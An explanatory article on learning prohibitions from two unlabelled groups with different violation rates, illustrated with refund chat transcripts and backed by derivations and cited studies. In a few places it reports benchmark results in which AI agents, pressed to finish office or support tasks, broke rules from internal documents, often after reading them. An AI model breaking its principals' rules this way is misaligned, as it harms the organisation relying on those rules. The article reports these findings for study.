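# Learning what is forbidden by comparing groups that break rules at different rates

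## What does it mean to learn a rule from groups instead of labelled violations?

A machine-learning system usually learns a prohibition from examples that people have individually labelled as breaking the rule or not. When it learns from groups instead, it receives two sets of unlabelled examples and only one fact about them, which is that one set contains a larger share of violations than the other. It has to work out from this which examples break the rule. This is a form of weak supervision, which means training on information coarser than one label per example.

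### The refund example

Suppose a company has two support teams that handle refunds by chat. The company forbids offering a refund before checking the customer's identity. Team A breaks this rule in 30% of its transcripts and team B in 10%. These rates come from an old audit, but the audited files are gone, so the company has no record of which transcripts contain violations. It wants a program that flags transcripts in which the refund offer came before the check.

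A *violation* is an item of behaviour that breaks the rule, here a transcript with a premature offer. In other settings, an item might be a message, a software agent's action or a robot's path across a room. A *group* is any source of such items, such as a team, an online community, a language model or a set of people demonstrating a task. A group's *violation rate* is the share of its items that are violations. The *rate gap* is the difference between two groups' violation rates, which is 20 percentage points for teams A and B. A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into classes. The company wants one that separates violations from compliant transcripts, but it can directly train only a *group classifier*, which predicts which team a transcript came from. A *group habit* is a feature that is more common in one group for reasons unrelated to the rule. For example, team A might open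 its chats with "Hey there" because its manager likes the phrase.

Team membership is a poor substitute for a label. With 1,000 transcripts from each team, A has 300 violations and B has 100. Labelling all of A's transcripts as violations and all of B's as compliant would mislabel 700 of A's and 100 of B's, or 40% of the total. Comparing the teams is still informative because premature offers are three times as common in A's transcripts. If the teams are otherwise alike, anything more common in A's transcripts is more common because it is associated with violations.

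### Labels are scarce, rankings of groups less so

Marking violations by hand is expensive, and people don't always agree on which transcripts break a rule. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) traces disagreements over safety labels to three causes: annotators misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or the annotators hold different values. The researchers had five language models label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and pairs of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the items. They also studied 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected to replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy did not clearly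 cover. Asking annotators for their reasons adds substantial cost, and people often misreport their own reasoning.

The refund rule has similar grey areas. It is unclear whether "I'm sure we can get your money back" is an offer, or whether a correct order number counts as an identity check. Comparing groups does not settle these disputes, because the audit's figures also depend on how someone reads the rule. But a stricter or looser reading may move both teams' rates and still leave A's higher, even though it changes the label on every borderline transcript.

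Sometimes no individual labels exist. In *Ballpark Learning*, Hope and Shahaf (2016) give the example of classifying Twitter users by political orientation when no user has declared one. Exact proportions are also hard to get, because polls and election results describe voters, who are a different population from Twitter users. But we can safely expect a higher share of Republicans among users from Republican-voting states. Hope and Shahaf's method learns from rankings and rough bounds of this kind. In one test, they grouped film reviews by whether they contained the word "great", "good" or "bad", and set loose limits on the share of favourable reviews in each group. Without any labelled reviews, the resulting classifier judged 71% of individual reviews correctly, about as many as an ordinary classifier trained on 100 labelled ones.

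Groups of AI agents can break rules at very different rates. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available language models on office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule found in an internal document. In one task, the rule required two signatures before a payment, and one signature was missing. When the software pressed the agents to keep working until the task was done, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Lee and colleagues could check every run with code. A company often can't do that with its own logs, but it could use these results to guess which of two models' logs contain more violations, if the ranking carries over to its own work.

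*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting closer to the refund example. It ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. A language model checked the conversations against four constraints, including identity verification and correct charges and refunds. The newest frontier models had markedly lower violation rates. So a company that replaced its support model last spring has reason to think its older logs contain more violations, even if nobody has read them. The newer model will also write differently and handle hard cases better, but those differences are unrelated to the refund rule.

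Even when both groups come from one model, they can differ in ways other than how often they break rules. Lee and colleagues ran each model with and without pressure to finish, and gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of tasks with the pressure and 64.9% without it, so its runs could form two groups with clearly different violation rates. But across the benchmark, the same pressure also raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41, so a group classifier could tell many of those runs apart by length alone.

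### Three other ways to teach a rule

A learner given labelled examples knows which transcripts contain a premature refund and has to find out what they have in common. When it compares groups instead, it has to find this out without knowing which transcripts contain one.

Visible punishment also picks out single acts. In the refund case, a supervisor would interrupt the chat whenever somebody offered money too early, and a newcomer reading along would see which message drew the rebuke. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated community in which a red cross marks any agent that has just broken a hidden norm. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, point out that a newcomer can hardly learn from sanctions in a society whose members mostly comply, because sanctions there are rare. They instead watch compliant agents, infer what each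 is trying to achieve, and list the other ways of achieving it. Anything that all the agents avoid may be forbidden. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never change planes in London, although the connection exists, there may be a rule against it. The basic method cannot handle agents who sometimes break the rule, so Oren and Meneguzzi add an extension that can. Group comparison assumes that both groups break the rule and uses the difference in how often they do.

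A written rule states directly what is forbidden, and the refund rule is only one sentence long. It serves as the example because anyone can check whether a learner has found it. A company that had this sentence could give it to a language model and ask for labels, though it would face the disagreements described above. Group comparison is more useful where nobody has written the rule down, where the wording is too vague to apply, or where practice has drifted away from the text. Knowing a rule also doesn't guarantee following it. In the runs where Lee and colleagues pressed agents to finish, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen.

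### Inferring norms from behaviour

The main reason to have an AI system work out prohibitions for itself is that instructions are incomplete. A company that tells a support agent to keep customers happy doesn't also say not to read one customer's address out to another. It relies on norms that both sides already know. An AI system that didn't know those norms would need a list of prohibitions that nobody could finish writing.

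A broader argument for learning prohibitions is that ordinary AI research keeps getting better at making systems do things, while the disasters would come from systems that cannot tell what is forbidden. A system that respected the prohibitions of the people around it could leave them in charge of the larger direction, even if nobody had yet worked out what people ultimately value. Norms seem easier to learn than values, since most people pick up the norms of a new workplace but few can state their own values precisely. However, a very capable system that pursues a goal within a fixed set of prohibitions is likely to find a harmful route that the set omits. Norms also change, and a classifier can at best learn the norms in force when its training transcripts were written.

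People infer norms from very little evidence. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people do this by treating a norm as a constraint that everyone in a setting shares, and a desire as belonging to one person. Their Bayesian models start from a degree of belief and revise it with each observation. Tan and Ong showed each of 200 participants in the United States two illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table although the restaurant has a tray-return station, and a bystander either asks the diner to return it or keeps quiet. In the other, a pedestrian drops crumpled paper in the street in front of a witness.

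For each story, a participant answered one of five sets of questions. Answers to four of the sets provided the models' inputs, such as how likely people are to return a tray when there is a norm of doing so but they don't want to. In the fifth, participants said what they concluded about norms and desires from what the characters did, and Tan and Ong compared those answers with the models' output. Participants' belief in the norm fell when the first character broke it and rose again when the bystander objected, so they were combining evidence from two people in different roles.

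The best model on average let norms influence both desires and actions, and its output correlated with participants' judgments at 0.94. A model in which desires are independent of norms reached 0.93, and one in which norms work only through desires reached 0.91. These scores are close, and Tan and Ong's preference for the best-scoring model rests more on participants' direct answers, in which norms changed both what people want and what they do at any given level of desire. A model without desires did far worse, at 0.38 for the trays and 0.46 for the litter. Many participants were sure that both norms existed before anybody in the story had acted, which left little room to observe a norm being learned from scratch.

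Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, gave participants no such head start. Participants watched groups of cartoon characters, some of which moved in straight lines, without knowing at first whether this was a norm. In the third experiment, they judged the probability of a norm to be 0.32 on average when a quarter of the observed characters moved that way, and 0.85 when all of them did. The best-fitting model in that experiment treated norms and desires as independent, unlike the model Tan and Ong preferred, so how people relate the two remains an open question.

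Participants inferred that people ought to do what most of the group did, although the behaviour was only moving in a straight line, which is neither right nor wrong in itself. A newcomer may be wise to make this inference, but it can also lead them to mistake a habit for a rule. Tan and Ong deliberately excluded mere regularities from their study on the ground that people can learn those directly by observation. A learner that compares two teams sees only regularities. It can connect them to a rule only through outside information that team A breaks the rule more often, and this information ranks the teams without identifying the violation.

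### Two questions

The method's guarantees depend on *shared class-conditionals*, the assumption that violations look the same whichever group commits them, and so does compliant behaviour. In the refund example, this means that A's premature offers read like B's, and A's proper refunds read like B's, so the two piles differ only in their proportions of each.

If the assumption fails, the classifier may learn some other difference between the teams. Suppose that "Hey there" opens 90% of A's chats and 5% of B's, while the premature offer appears in 30% of A's and 10% of B's. The greeting separates the teams far better, so training that rewards telling them apart will favour it. The classifier would then flag an agent in team B who says "Hey there" but checked everything, and would miss one in team A who checked nothing but greets customers formally.

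Learners do pick up such extras. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in communities that enforced one arbitrary norm and also showed several meaningless quirks. The agents copied the quirks along with the norm. Hope and Shahaf saw a similar effect in tweets from 2010. When they ranked California above New York and Washington state above Pennsylvania, their method returned regional slang, such as "hella" for the West Coast. They then ranked Alabama above Florida above New York to bring out differences in religiosity, and removed words missing from a standard dictionary database so that local vernacular wouldn't dominate. The top words at the Alabama end included "easter" and "pray", but also "road", "trip" and "drove".

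## Why can comparing two groups stand in for labels?

Suppose for now that the agents on teams A and B write alike, serve the same kinds of customer, and differ only in how often they offer a refund before checking identity. Then a program that learns to tell the teams' transcripts apart also learns to rank transcripts by how likely they are to break the rule. If the company also knows the two teams' violation rates, it can estimate, without any labelled transcripts, how many violations a detector catches.

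### Each team's transcripts are a mixture

Let x stand for a transcript, or for whatever features of it the program uses. Write v(x) for the probability that a randomly chosen violation looks like x, and c(x) for the same probability among compliant transcripts. A transcript from team A is a violation with probability θ_A and compliant otherwise, and likewise for team B. The probability of drawing x from each team is therefore

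p_A(x) = θ_A v(x) + (1 − θ_A) c(x)

p_B(x) = θ_B v(x) + (1 − θ_B) c(x)

The same v and c appear in both lines. This is the assumption of shared class-conditionals in symbols.

A simple text search could find a marker such as the word "refund" appearing before the identity check. The marker is absent from some violations, such as those in which the agent says "we'll send your money back", and present in some compliant transcripts, such as those in which the agent only mentions the refund policy. If it appears in 60% of violations and 5% of compliant transcripts, and the violation rates are 30% for A and 10% for B, then it appears in 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5% of A's transcripts and 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5% of B's. The company can observe the 21.5% and the 10.5%, but not the 60% and the 5%.

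Subtracting the second mixture from the first gives

p_A(x) − p_B(x) = (θ_A − θ_B) × (v(x) − c(x))

For the marker, the 11-point difference between the teams is 0.2 times the 55-point difference between violations and compliant transcripts. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for the average of any bounded quantity, such as a transcript's length or a classifier's score. The rate gap shrinks every difference by the same factor without changing its direction. A feature that is equally common in violations and compliant transcripts is also equally common in both teams, so it doesn't help a group classifier.

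### The best group classifier ranks violations correctly

Let r = v(x)/c(x), the number of times likelier x is among violations than among compliant transcripts. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that the best detector flags the transcripts with the highest r. No other detector catches more violations for the same share of false alarms. By the same lemma, the best way to tell the teams apart is to use the ratio p_A(x)/p_B(x). Dividing both mixtures by c(x) connects the two ratios:

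p_A/p_B = (θ_A r + 1 − θ_A) / (θ_B r + 1 − θ_B)

The derivative of this expression with respect to r is (θ_A − θ_B) / (θ_B r + 1 − θ_B)². The denominator is a square, so the derivative is positive whenever θ_A exceeds θ_B. A transcript with a higher r therefore has a higher p_A/p_B, so the best group classifier ranks all transcripts in the same order as the best violation detector.

In the refund example, r is 60/5 = 12 for a transcript with the marker and 40/95 = 0.42 for one without. The corresponding values of p_A/p_B are 2.05 and 0.88, which are much closer together but in the same order. Even a transcript that could only be a violation is just three times as likely to come from A as from B. If the company trains on equal numbers of transcripts from each team, the best group classifier never assigns team A a probability above 75% or below about 44%.

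A company could easily mistake such a classifier for a failure. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, which *Learning to Classify from Impure Samples with High-Dimensional Data* (2018) defines as the probability that a classifier scores an item of the wanted class above an item of the other class. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses a formula that links the error in ranking the groups to the error in ranking the true classes. In terms of AUC, it becomes

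group AUC = 0.5 + (θ_A − θ_B) × (violation AUC − 0.5)

With a rate gap of 0.2, a perfect violation detector gets an AUC of only 0.60 at telling the teams apart.

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, named the method and proved the ranking theorem as above. They acknowledge that Blanchard and colleagues had already published a version of it for noisy labels, labels that are sometimes wrong. Learning from two mixed groups is mathematically equivalent to learning from noisy labels. If all of team A's transcripts are labelled as rule-breaking and all of B's as clean, 70% of A's labels and 10% of B's are wrong. According to *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020), this kind of noise can be undone if the two error shares add up to less than one. Here they add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the gap between the teams' rule-breaking rates. *On Symmetric Losses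 for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with discovering that the AUC can be optimised this way.

The company doesn't need to know either team's violation rate, but it must know which team's is higher. If it gets the order wrong, the ranking is reversed and the program flags the most compliant transcripts. The theorem describes the best possible classifier, and a real one comes close only with enough data and a flexible enough model.

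A ranking also needs a cut-off. A group classifier trained on equal numbers of transcripts from each team switches from "B" to "A" where p_A = p_B, which is where r = 1. That cut-off minimizes mistakes if half of all transcripts are violations. But only 20% of the two teams' pooled transcripts are violations, so flagging a transcript reduces mistakes only if r is above 4. The company should therefore flag a transcript only when the group classifier gives team A a probability above 59%.

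### The test on quark and gluon jets

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler developed the method for particle physics. Quarks and gluons are two kinds of subatomic particle, and when a collision throws one out, it produces a narrow spray of other particles called a jet. Physicists want to know which kind started a given jet, but real jets come without labels. They usually train classifiers on simulated jets, so the classifiers may learn errors in the simulation. However, real collisions provide samples with different proportions of quark and gluon jets.

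Metodiev and colleagues tested the idea on 200,000 simulated events, where they knew each jet's true label. They described each jet by five numbers, including how many particles it contained, its width and its mass, and gave these to a small neural network. They combined pure quark and pure gluon samples into two mixtures, one with 80% quark jets and the other with 20%. A network trained only to tell the mixtures apart, using 150,000 events, separated quark jets from gluon jets about as well as one trained on true labels. They also varied the proportions and found that performance fell less as the mixtures became more alike when they trained on 150,000 events rather than 25,000.

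The test shows that an ordinary network can come close to the theoretical optimum. It doesn't test the assumption of shared class-conditionals, which held by construction because both mixtures drew on the same pure samples. At a real collider, the quark-rich sample would be jets produced with a Z boson, and the gluon-rich sample would come from events with two jets. Metodiev and colleagues point out that a quark jet isn't quite the same in the two settings, because its radiation partly depends on the rest of the event. *Quark Gluon Jet Discrimination with Weakly Supervised Learning* (2020) later trained on simulated events of these two kinds. It states the guarantee with the same condition, that the samples must differ only in their quark and gluon fractions.

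### Recovering the 60% and the 5%

If the company knows both violation rates, it can do more than rank. The two mixtures are two equations with two unknowns, v and c. To eliminate c, multiply the first equation by (1 − θ_B) and the second by (1 − θ_A), and subtract. To eliminate v, multiply the second by θ_A and the first by θ_B, and subtract. The results are

v = [(1 − θ_B) p_A − (1 − θ_A) p_B] / (θ_A − θ_B)

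c = [θ_A p_B − θ_B p_A] / (θ_A − θ_B)

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) writes the same solution as a weighted combination of the two unlabelled sets, in which the weights add up to one. For the refund teams, v = 4.5 p_A − 3.5 p_B and c = 1.5 p_B − 0.5 p_A. Putting in the observed shares of the marker gives

violations: 4.5 × 21.5% − 3.5 × 10.5% = 96.75% − 36.75% = 60%

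compliant transcripts: 1.5 × 10.5% − 0.5 × 21.5% = 15.75% − 10.75% = 5%

The company now knows that the marker catches 60% of violations and raises a false alarm on 5% of compliant transcripts. Given these figures and each team's violation rate, about 84% of the transcripts the marker flags in team A are real violations, compared with 57% in team B.

The same calculation works for a trained classifier at any cut-off, because it needs only the share of each team's transcripts that the classifier flags. Metodiev and colleagues suggest using it to choose the cut-off, by training on two large samples with unknown proportions and then calibrating on two smaller samples with known proportions. How accurate the rates have to be, and whether they can be estimated from the data alone, are separate questions.

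Two groups can separate two classes, but a second rule adds a third class. Suppose some transcripts contain a premature offer, others reveal another customer's address, and the rest are compliant. *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such cases. For three classes, the analysis assumes that the company's groups include three whose blends are independent, meaning that none of these blends can be made by combining the other two. A classifier trained to name the group gives each item one probability per group. These sets of probabilities all lie within a shape whose corners correspond to the pure classes. With three classes the shape is a triangle. With two teams it is a line, which runs from 44% to 75% for the refund data.

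Finding the corners requires some items that could belong to only one class. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues recovered classes this way from mixtures of handwritten digits, everyday objects and galaxies, without using labels or known proportions in training. The method doesn't name the classes, so the company would still need outside information to tell which corner represents the premature offer. If a class looks different from one group to the next, the problem no longer has a well-defined solution.

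### Training a detector on its estimated error rate

A company that wants the fewest mistakes can also train for that directly instead of training a group classifier and moving its cut-off. Machine-learning systems learn by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the right answer. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and its average is the error rate. The expected loss where the classifier will be used is called its *risk*. If violations make up a share π of the transcripts there, then

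risk = π × (average loss on violations) + (1 − π) × (average loss on compliant transcripts)

Computing this risk normally takes labelled transcripts of both kinds. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do it with two unlabelled sets, and named the method unlabeled-unlabeled (UU) learning. The method replaces v and c with combinations of p_A and p_B, as in the solution above, which turns the risk into a weighted sum of four averages. Two are the average loss on A's transcripts, first with every transcript counted as a violation and then with every one counted as compliant. The other two are the same averages for B. The weights below are for the refund teams with π = 20%.

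| | Loss if all count as violations | Loss if all count as compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | (1 − θ_B) π / (θ_A − θ_B) = 0.9 | −θ_B (1 − π) / (θ_A − θ_B) = −0.4 |
| Team B | −(1 − θ_A) π / (θ_A − θ_B) = −0.7 | θ_A (1 − π) / (θ_A − θ_B) = 1.2 |

The "refund" marker can be used to check the weighted sum. It flags 21.5% of A's transcripts, so its error rate on A would be 78.5% if all of them were violations and 21.5% if all were compliant. For B, the corresponding error rates are 89.5% and 10.5%. The weighted sum is 0.9 × 78.5% − 0.4 × 21.5% − 0.7 × 89.5% + 1.2 × 10.5% = 12%. This matches the marker's true error rate. Violations make up 20% of transcripts, and the marker misses 40% of them, which is 8% of all transcripts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 80% that are compliant, which adds 4%. The company can therefore measure a detector's error rate without any labels.

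Lu and colleagues also proved that one unlabelled set is not enough for this, even if its violation rate is known. With a single set of transcripts, the averages we can compute depend only on how many the detector flags, so a perfect detector that flags the right 20% and a useless one that flags a random 20% get the same estimate.

Their proof shows by contradiction that no weights work for one pile. Suppose the estimate is one weight times the share flagged plus another weight times the share not flagged, and that π is 20%. A detector that flags everything has a true error rate of 80%, so the first weight must be 0.8. One that flags nothing has an error rate of 20%, so the second must be 0.2. A perfect detector should then get an estimate of zero, but any mixture of 0.8 and 0.2 is at least 0.2. The same argument works for every π except 0 and 1, where there is only one class. With two piles,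 the corresponding equations do have a solution, which is the four weights in the table.

The impossibility result is about estimating the risk of an arbitrary classifier, so a program can still sort one pile into clusters, one of which might contain the violations. But refund chats might instead cluster by product or by how angry the customer is, and the company couldn't tell from the pile alone whether they had.

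*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) describes some more familiar methods as special cases of UU learning. If A contains only violations and B only compliant transcripts, two of the weights become zero and the formula reduces to ordinary learning from labels. If A contains only violations and B is a sample of the transcripts the detector will be used on, it becomes positive-unlabeled (PU) learning.

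Lu and colleagues tested the method on image collections with known labels, dividing each into two classes, such as even and odd handwritten digits. They built two sets, one with 90% even digits and one with 10%, and hid the labels. A network trained by UU learning misclassified 2.4% of new digits, compared with 1.4% for a network trained on all the true labels and 3.6% for one trained on a tenth of them. For photographs of animals and vehicles, the error rates were 11.0%, 9.3% and 12.5%, in that order.

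Using the right π matters most when one class is rare. Lu and colleagues tested UU learning on a small set of handwritten digits in which the target class made up 10% of the data. Its error was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for an otherwise identical network that assumed the two classes were equally common. Violations are often rare too, so a company that labels the worse team's transcripts as violations and trains as usual may rank transcripts well but flag far too many.

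### When the estimated error falls below zero

Two of the four weights are negative. This is harmless with unlimited data, because the negative terms cancel the parts of the positive terms that come from the wrong class. But when the training set is limited, a flexible neural network can use the negative terms to lower its training loss by memorising which team each transcript came from.

Suppose the network flags all of A's training transcripts and none of B's. The positive terms measure its errors as if all of A's transcripts were violations and all of B's were compliant, so both are zero. The negative terms use the opposite labels, so both are as large as possible. The estimated risk is −0.4 − 0.7 = −1.1, an error rate of minus 110%. A perfect detector gets an estimate of about zero, so training pushes the network towards memorising the team list instead. Some losses used in practice have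 no upper limit, and with those the estimate can fall much further.

In *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that several kinds of network, trained with several losses, became much worse on new data at about the point in training when the estimated risk went negative. The decline was far smaller for linear models, which cannot memorise as much. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of discouraging memorisation, did not solve the problem.

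Their correction splits the estimate into two parts. The table's first column estimates the loss from missed violations, and its second column estimates the loss from false alarms. Neither true loss can be negative, although its estimate can. The simplest version of the correction replaces a negative part with zero, but then the network can't learn from the data behind that part. It also gives the memorised team list an estimate of zero, the same as a perfect detector. The second version takes the absolute value of each part, which turns the list's −0.7 and −0.4 into a loss of 1.1. The third also turns negative values positive, but multiplies them by an adjustable factor. All three versions make the estimate slightly too high on average, by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the data grow.

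The difference was largest when the two sets were similar. With 60% and 40% even digits, the uncorrected network peaked at about 91% accuracy during training but ended at 53%, barely better than guessing. A simple linear model without correction got 87%. The network ended at 79% with the absolute value, 88% with negative parts set to zero, and 90% with the adjustable factor. These results support Lu and colleagues' conjecture that the negative estimate causes the damage. Kumagai and colleagues describe such corrections, the absolute value in particular, as common practice.

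Zhang and colleagues avoid the subtraction. A perfect detector would flag exactly 30% of A's transcripts and 10% of B's, so their method penalises any departure from those targets. A detector could meet A's target by flagging the wrong 30%. But if violations look the same in both teams, and so do compliant transcripts, only a detector that catches every violation and raises no false alarms can meet both targets. This argument holds for the whole population of transcripts, but in a small training set, a network could still meet the targets by memorising an arbitrary selection.

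### What a small rate gap costs

Every formula that recovers v or c divides by θ_A − θ_B, which also divides the chance variation in the observed shares. Zhang and colleagues prove that a rate gap of Δ magnifies the sampling error in a difference between the two classes by a factor of at most 1/Δ, or at most five when the gap is 20 points.

For the estimate of 60%, the cost can be worked out exactly. A share p measured on n transcripts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where the variance is the square of the typical error. The estimate is 4.5 times A's share minus 3.5 times B's. Its variance with n transcripts from each team is therefore

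(4.5² × 0.215 × 0.785 + 3.5² × 0.105 × 0.895) / n = 4.57/n

If the company had m labelled violations and counted how many contained the marker, the variance would be 0.6 × 0.4/m = 0.24/m. For the same precision, n has to be 4.57/0.24 ≈ 19 times m, so matching 100 labelled violations takes about 1,900 unlabelled transcripts from each team. Alternatively, staff could find 100 violations by reading about 330 of team A's transcripts. Whether the comparison is worthwhile depends on how much cheaper it is to export 3,800 transcripts than to have somebody read 330.

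The amount of data needed rises quickly as the teams' violation rates get closer. The table keeps the marker at 60% and 5% and changes only the violation rates.

| Violation rates of A and B | Rate gap | Typical error in the 60%, with 1,000 transcripts per team | Transcripts per team to match one labelled violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 80 points | 1.8 points | 1.3 |
| 30% and 10% | 20 points | 6.8 points | 19 |
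| 25% and 15% | 10 points | 13 points | 73 |
| 22% and 18% | 4 points | 33 points | 449 |

Halving the gap between the teams' violation rates from 20 points to 10 roughly doubles the error, so getting the same accuracy takes almost four times as many transcripts. With a gap of 4 points, we can learn almost nothing from 1,000 transcripts per team about how common the marker is among violations. If the rates are equal, the two mixtures are identical, and no amount of data helps.

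Trained classifiers follow the same pattern. The error bound that Lu and colleagues proved for UU learning in 2018 also grows in proportion to 1/(θ_A − θ_B). In their test with 40,000 handwritten digits, the error rose from 2.3% with sets at 90% and 10% to 3.0% at 80% and 20%, and to 4.2% at 70% and 30%. The increase is mild, probably because even and odd digits are easy to tell apart and 40,000 is a large sample.

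Zhang and colleagues tested smaller gaps. On the same kind of digits, their method was 95% accurate with rates of 20% and 80%, 93% with 20% and 60%, but only 75% with 20% and 40%. It reached 84% with rates of 40% and 60%, so accuracy depends on the rates themselves as well as the gap between them. The refund teams' gap of 20 points matches the smallest gap in these image tests.

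## How much must be known about each group's violation rate?

The refund company may know both teams' violation rates, only that team A's is higher, or neither the rates nor their order. If it knows only which team breaks the rule more often, it can rank transcripts by how suspicious they are. The ranking is enough for staff who want to read the 50 most suspicious transcripts, but it doesn't show how far down the list the violations go. *AUC Optimization from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets* (2023) extends such rankings to any number of groups, provided the learner is given the groups' order by violation rate and at least two of the rates differ.

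Converting a ranking into probabilities requires knowing the violation rates. If a transcript is r times as likely among violations as among compliant transcripts, and a share π of all transcripts are violations, it is a violation with probability πr / (πr + 1 − π). The "refund" marker has r = 12, so when π is 20%, a transcript containing it has a 75% chance of being a violation. Calculating r from a group classifier requires both teams' rates. The third rate, π, depends on where the company uses the detector. Lu and colleagues' 2018 UU method requires all three. Kumagai and colleagues' 2026 method, which also allows the data to change between training and use, assumes that five rates are known. Some methods avoid rates by giving missed violations and false alarms equal weight, but Lu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this biases the classifier unless violations and compliant transcripts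 are about equally common.

If the company knows only that the rates differ, it can't tell which end of the ranking holds the violations. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues write that the group classifier is optimal only "up to the orientation of the score". Violation rates of 30% and 10% produce the same transcripts as rates of 70% and 90% under the opposite rule, which forbids everything except premature offers. A learner that chose the wrong end would flag agents for checking identity first. In this example, the company would only need to know that both teams comply most of the time, because any explanation in which B is the worse team puts B's violation rate above 50%.

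### Mistaking 30% for 40%

Suppose the old audit overstated team A's rate, and the company puts 40% and 10% into the formulas that recover the two classes from the two mixtures.

| | With the correct 30% and 10% | With the wrong 40% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that contain the marker | 60% | 43.5% |
| Compliant transcripts that contain it | 5% | 6.8% |
| Team A's marked transcripts that are violations | 84% | 81% |
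| Team B's marked transcripts that are violations | 57% | 41% |
| Estimated error rate of a perfect detector | 0% | 10% |

The company now thinks the marker is worse than it is. The mistake also distorts the figures for team B, even though the company has that team's rate right. With the wrong rates, the formula for violations returns a mix of 70% violations and 30% compliant transcripts. A perfect detector would reject the compliant ones, and the company would count this as missing 30% of violations.

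The wrong rates don't change the ranking, and they barely change the cut-off. The company should flag a transcript when the group classifier gives team A a probability above 59%, and with the wrong rates it would use 60%. The difference is small because the company also overestimates the overall share of violations, at 25% instead of 20%, which nearly cancels the effect of the wrong rate for A. If it combined the wrong rate for A with the correct 20%, the cut-off would rise to 63%.

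In 2018, Lu and colleagues gave their method rates up to 20% too high or too low, so that a true 70% might become 84%, and concluded that it is fairly robust. On handwritten digits with true rates of 70% and 30%, the classification error stayed between 4.19% and 4.25%, compared with 4.24% for the correct rates. On photographs it stayed between 11.9% and 12.2%. But the two classes were almost equally common in both collections. When they are exactly equal, the best cut-off is where a transcript is equally likely to come from either group, whatever the groups' rates are. The test is therefore weak evidence about rules that people seldom break. It also measured only classification errors, and a company that wants to report how often its staff break the rule needs more accurate rates than one that only wants to flag transcripts.

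### Why the transcripts don't reveal the mistake

The company could not discover that the 40% is wrong by collecting more transcripts. With the wrong rates, its "violations" are 70% real violations, and its "compliant transcripts" are 3.3% real violations. Mixing the two 40 to 60, as the company believes team A does, gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 3.3% = 30% real violations, which is team A's true rate. Mixing them 10 to 90 gives 10%, which is team B's. The true rates and the wrong rates therefore predict the same transcripts in the same proportions, and the company can't choose between them without a further assumption. Statisticians call such rates *unidentifiable*.

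The transcripts rule out some rates. Suppose some transcripts could only be violations and others could only be compliant. The first kind is three times as common in team A as in team B, so A's violation rate must be at least three times B's. With a smaller ratio, the formula for the compliant class would give some transcripts a negative probability. By the same argument, the share of compliant transcripts in A can be at most 7/9 of the share in B. Rates of 20% for A and 10% for B are therefore impossible, but 40% and 10%, 50% and 10%, and even 100% and 0% all fit.

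### Irreducibility

Most estimators get a single answer by assuming *irreducibility*, which means that the distribution of compliant items can't be written as a mixture of the violation distribution and something else. When both groups contain violations and compliant items, the assumption must also hold with the two classes swapped, and is then called *mutual irreducibility*. It holds if each class includes some items that couldn't belong to the other.

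Under this assumption, the limits in the previous section become equations. A's violation rate is exactly three times B's, and its compliant share is exactly 7/9 of B's. Only rates of 30% for A and 10% for B satisfy both. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes the assumption as a preference for the rates that make the two classes as different as possible. The difference between the classes equals the difference between the teams divided by the gap between their violation rates, so this means choosing the smallest gap that fits the data.

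The assumption can easily fail. Suppose 10% of compliant transcripts involve customers who proved their identity by phone before the chat. These chats read exactly like violations, so an estimator counts them as violations and returns 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 37% for team A and 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 19% for team B. Poor features cause a different error. If the program uses only the "refund" marker, every transcript could belong to either class. The estimator then treats the marker as the violation and returns 21.5% for team A and 10.5% for team B, the shares of their transcripts that contain it.

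*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) studies the simpler case in which one group contains only the class of interest. There, the estimated rate is always too high when irreducibility fails. In one of the paper's examples, irreducibility fails for a radiation detector because background radiation can have any energy that the source of interest has. In another, it fails for a shop estimating what share of people will buy a product, because no combination of age, income or other traits makes a purchase certain.

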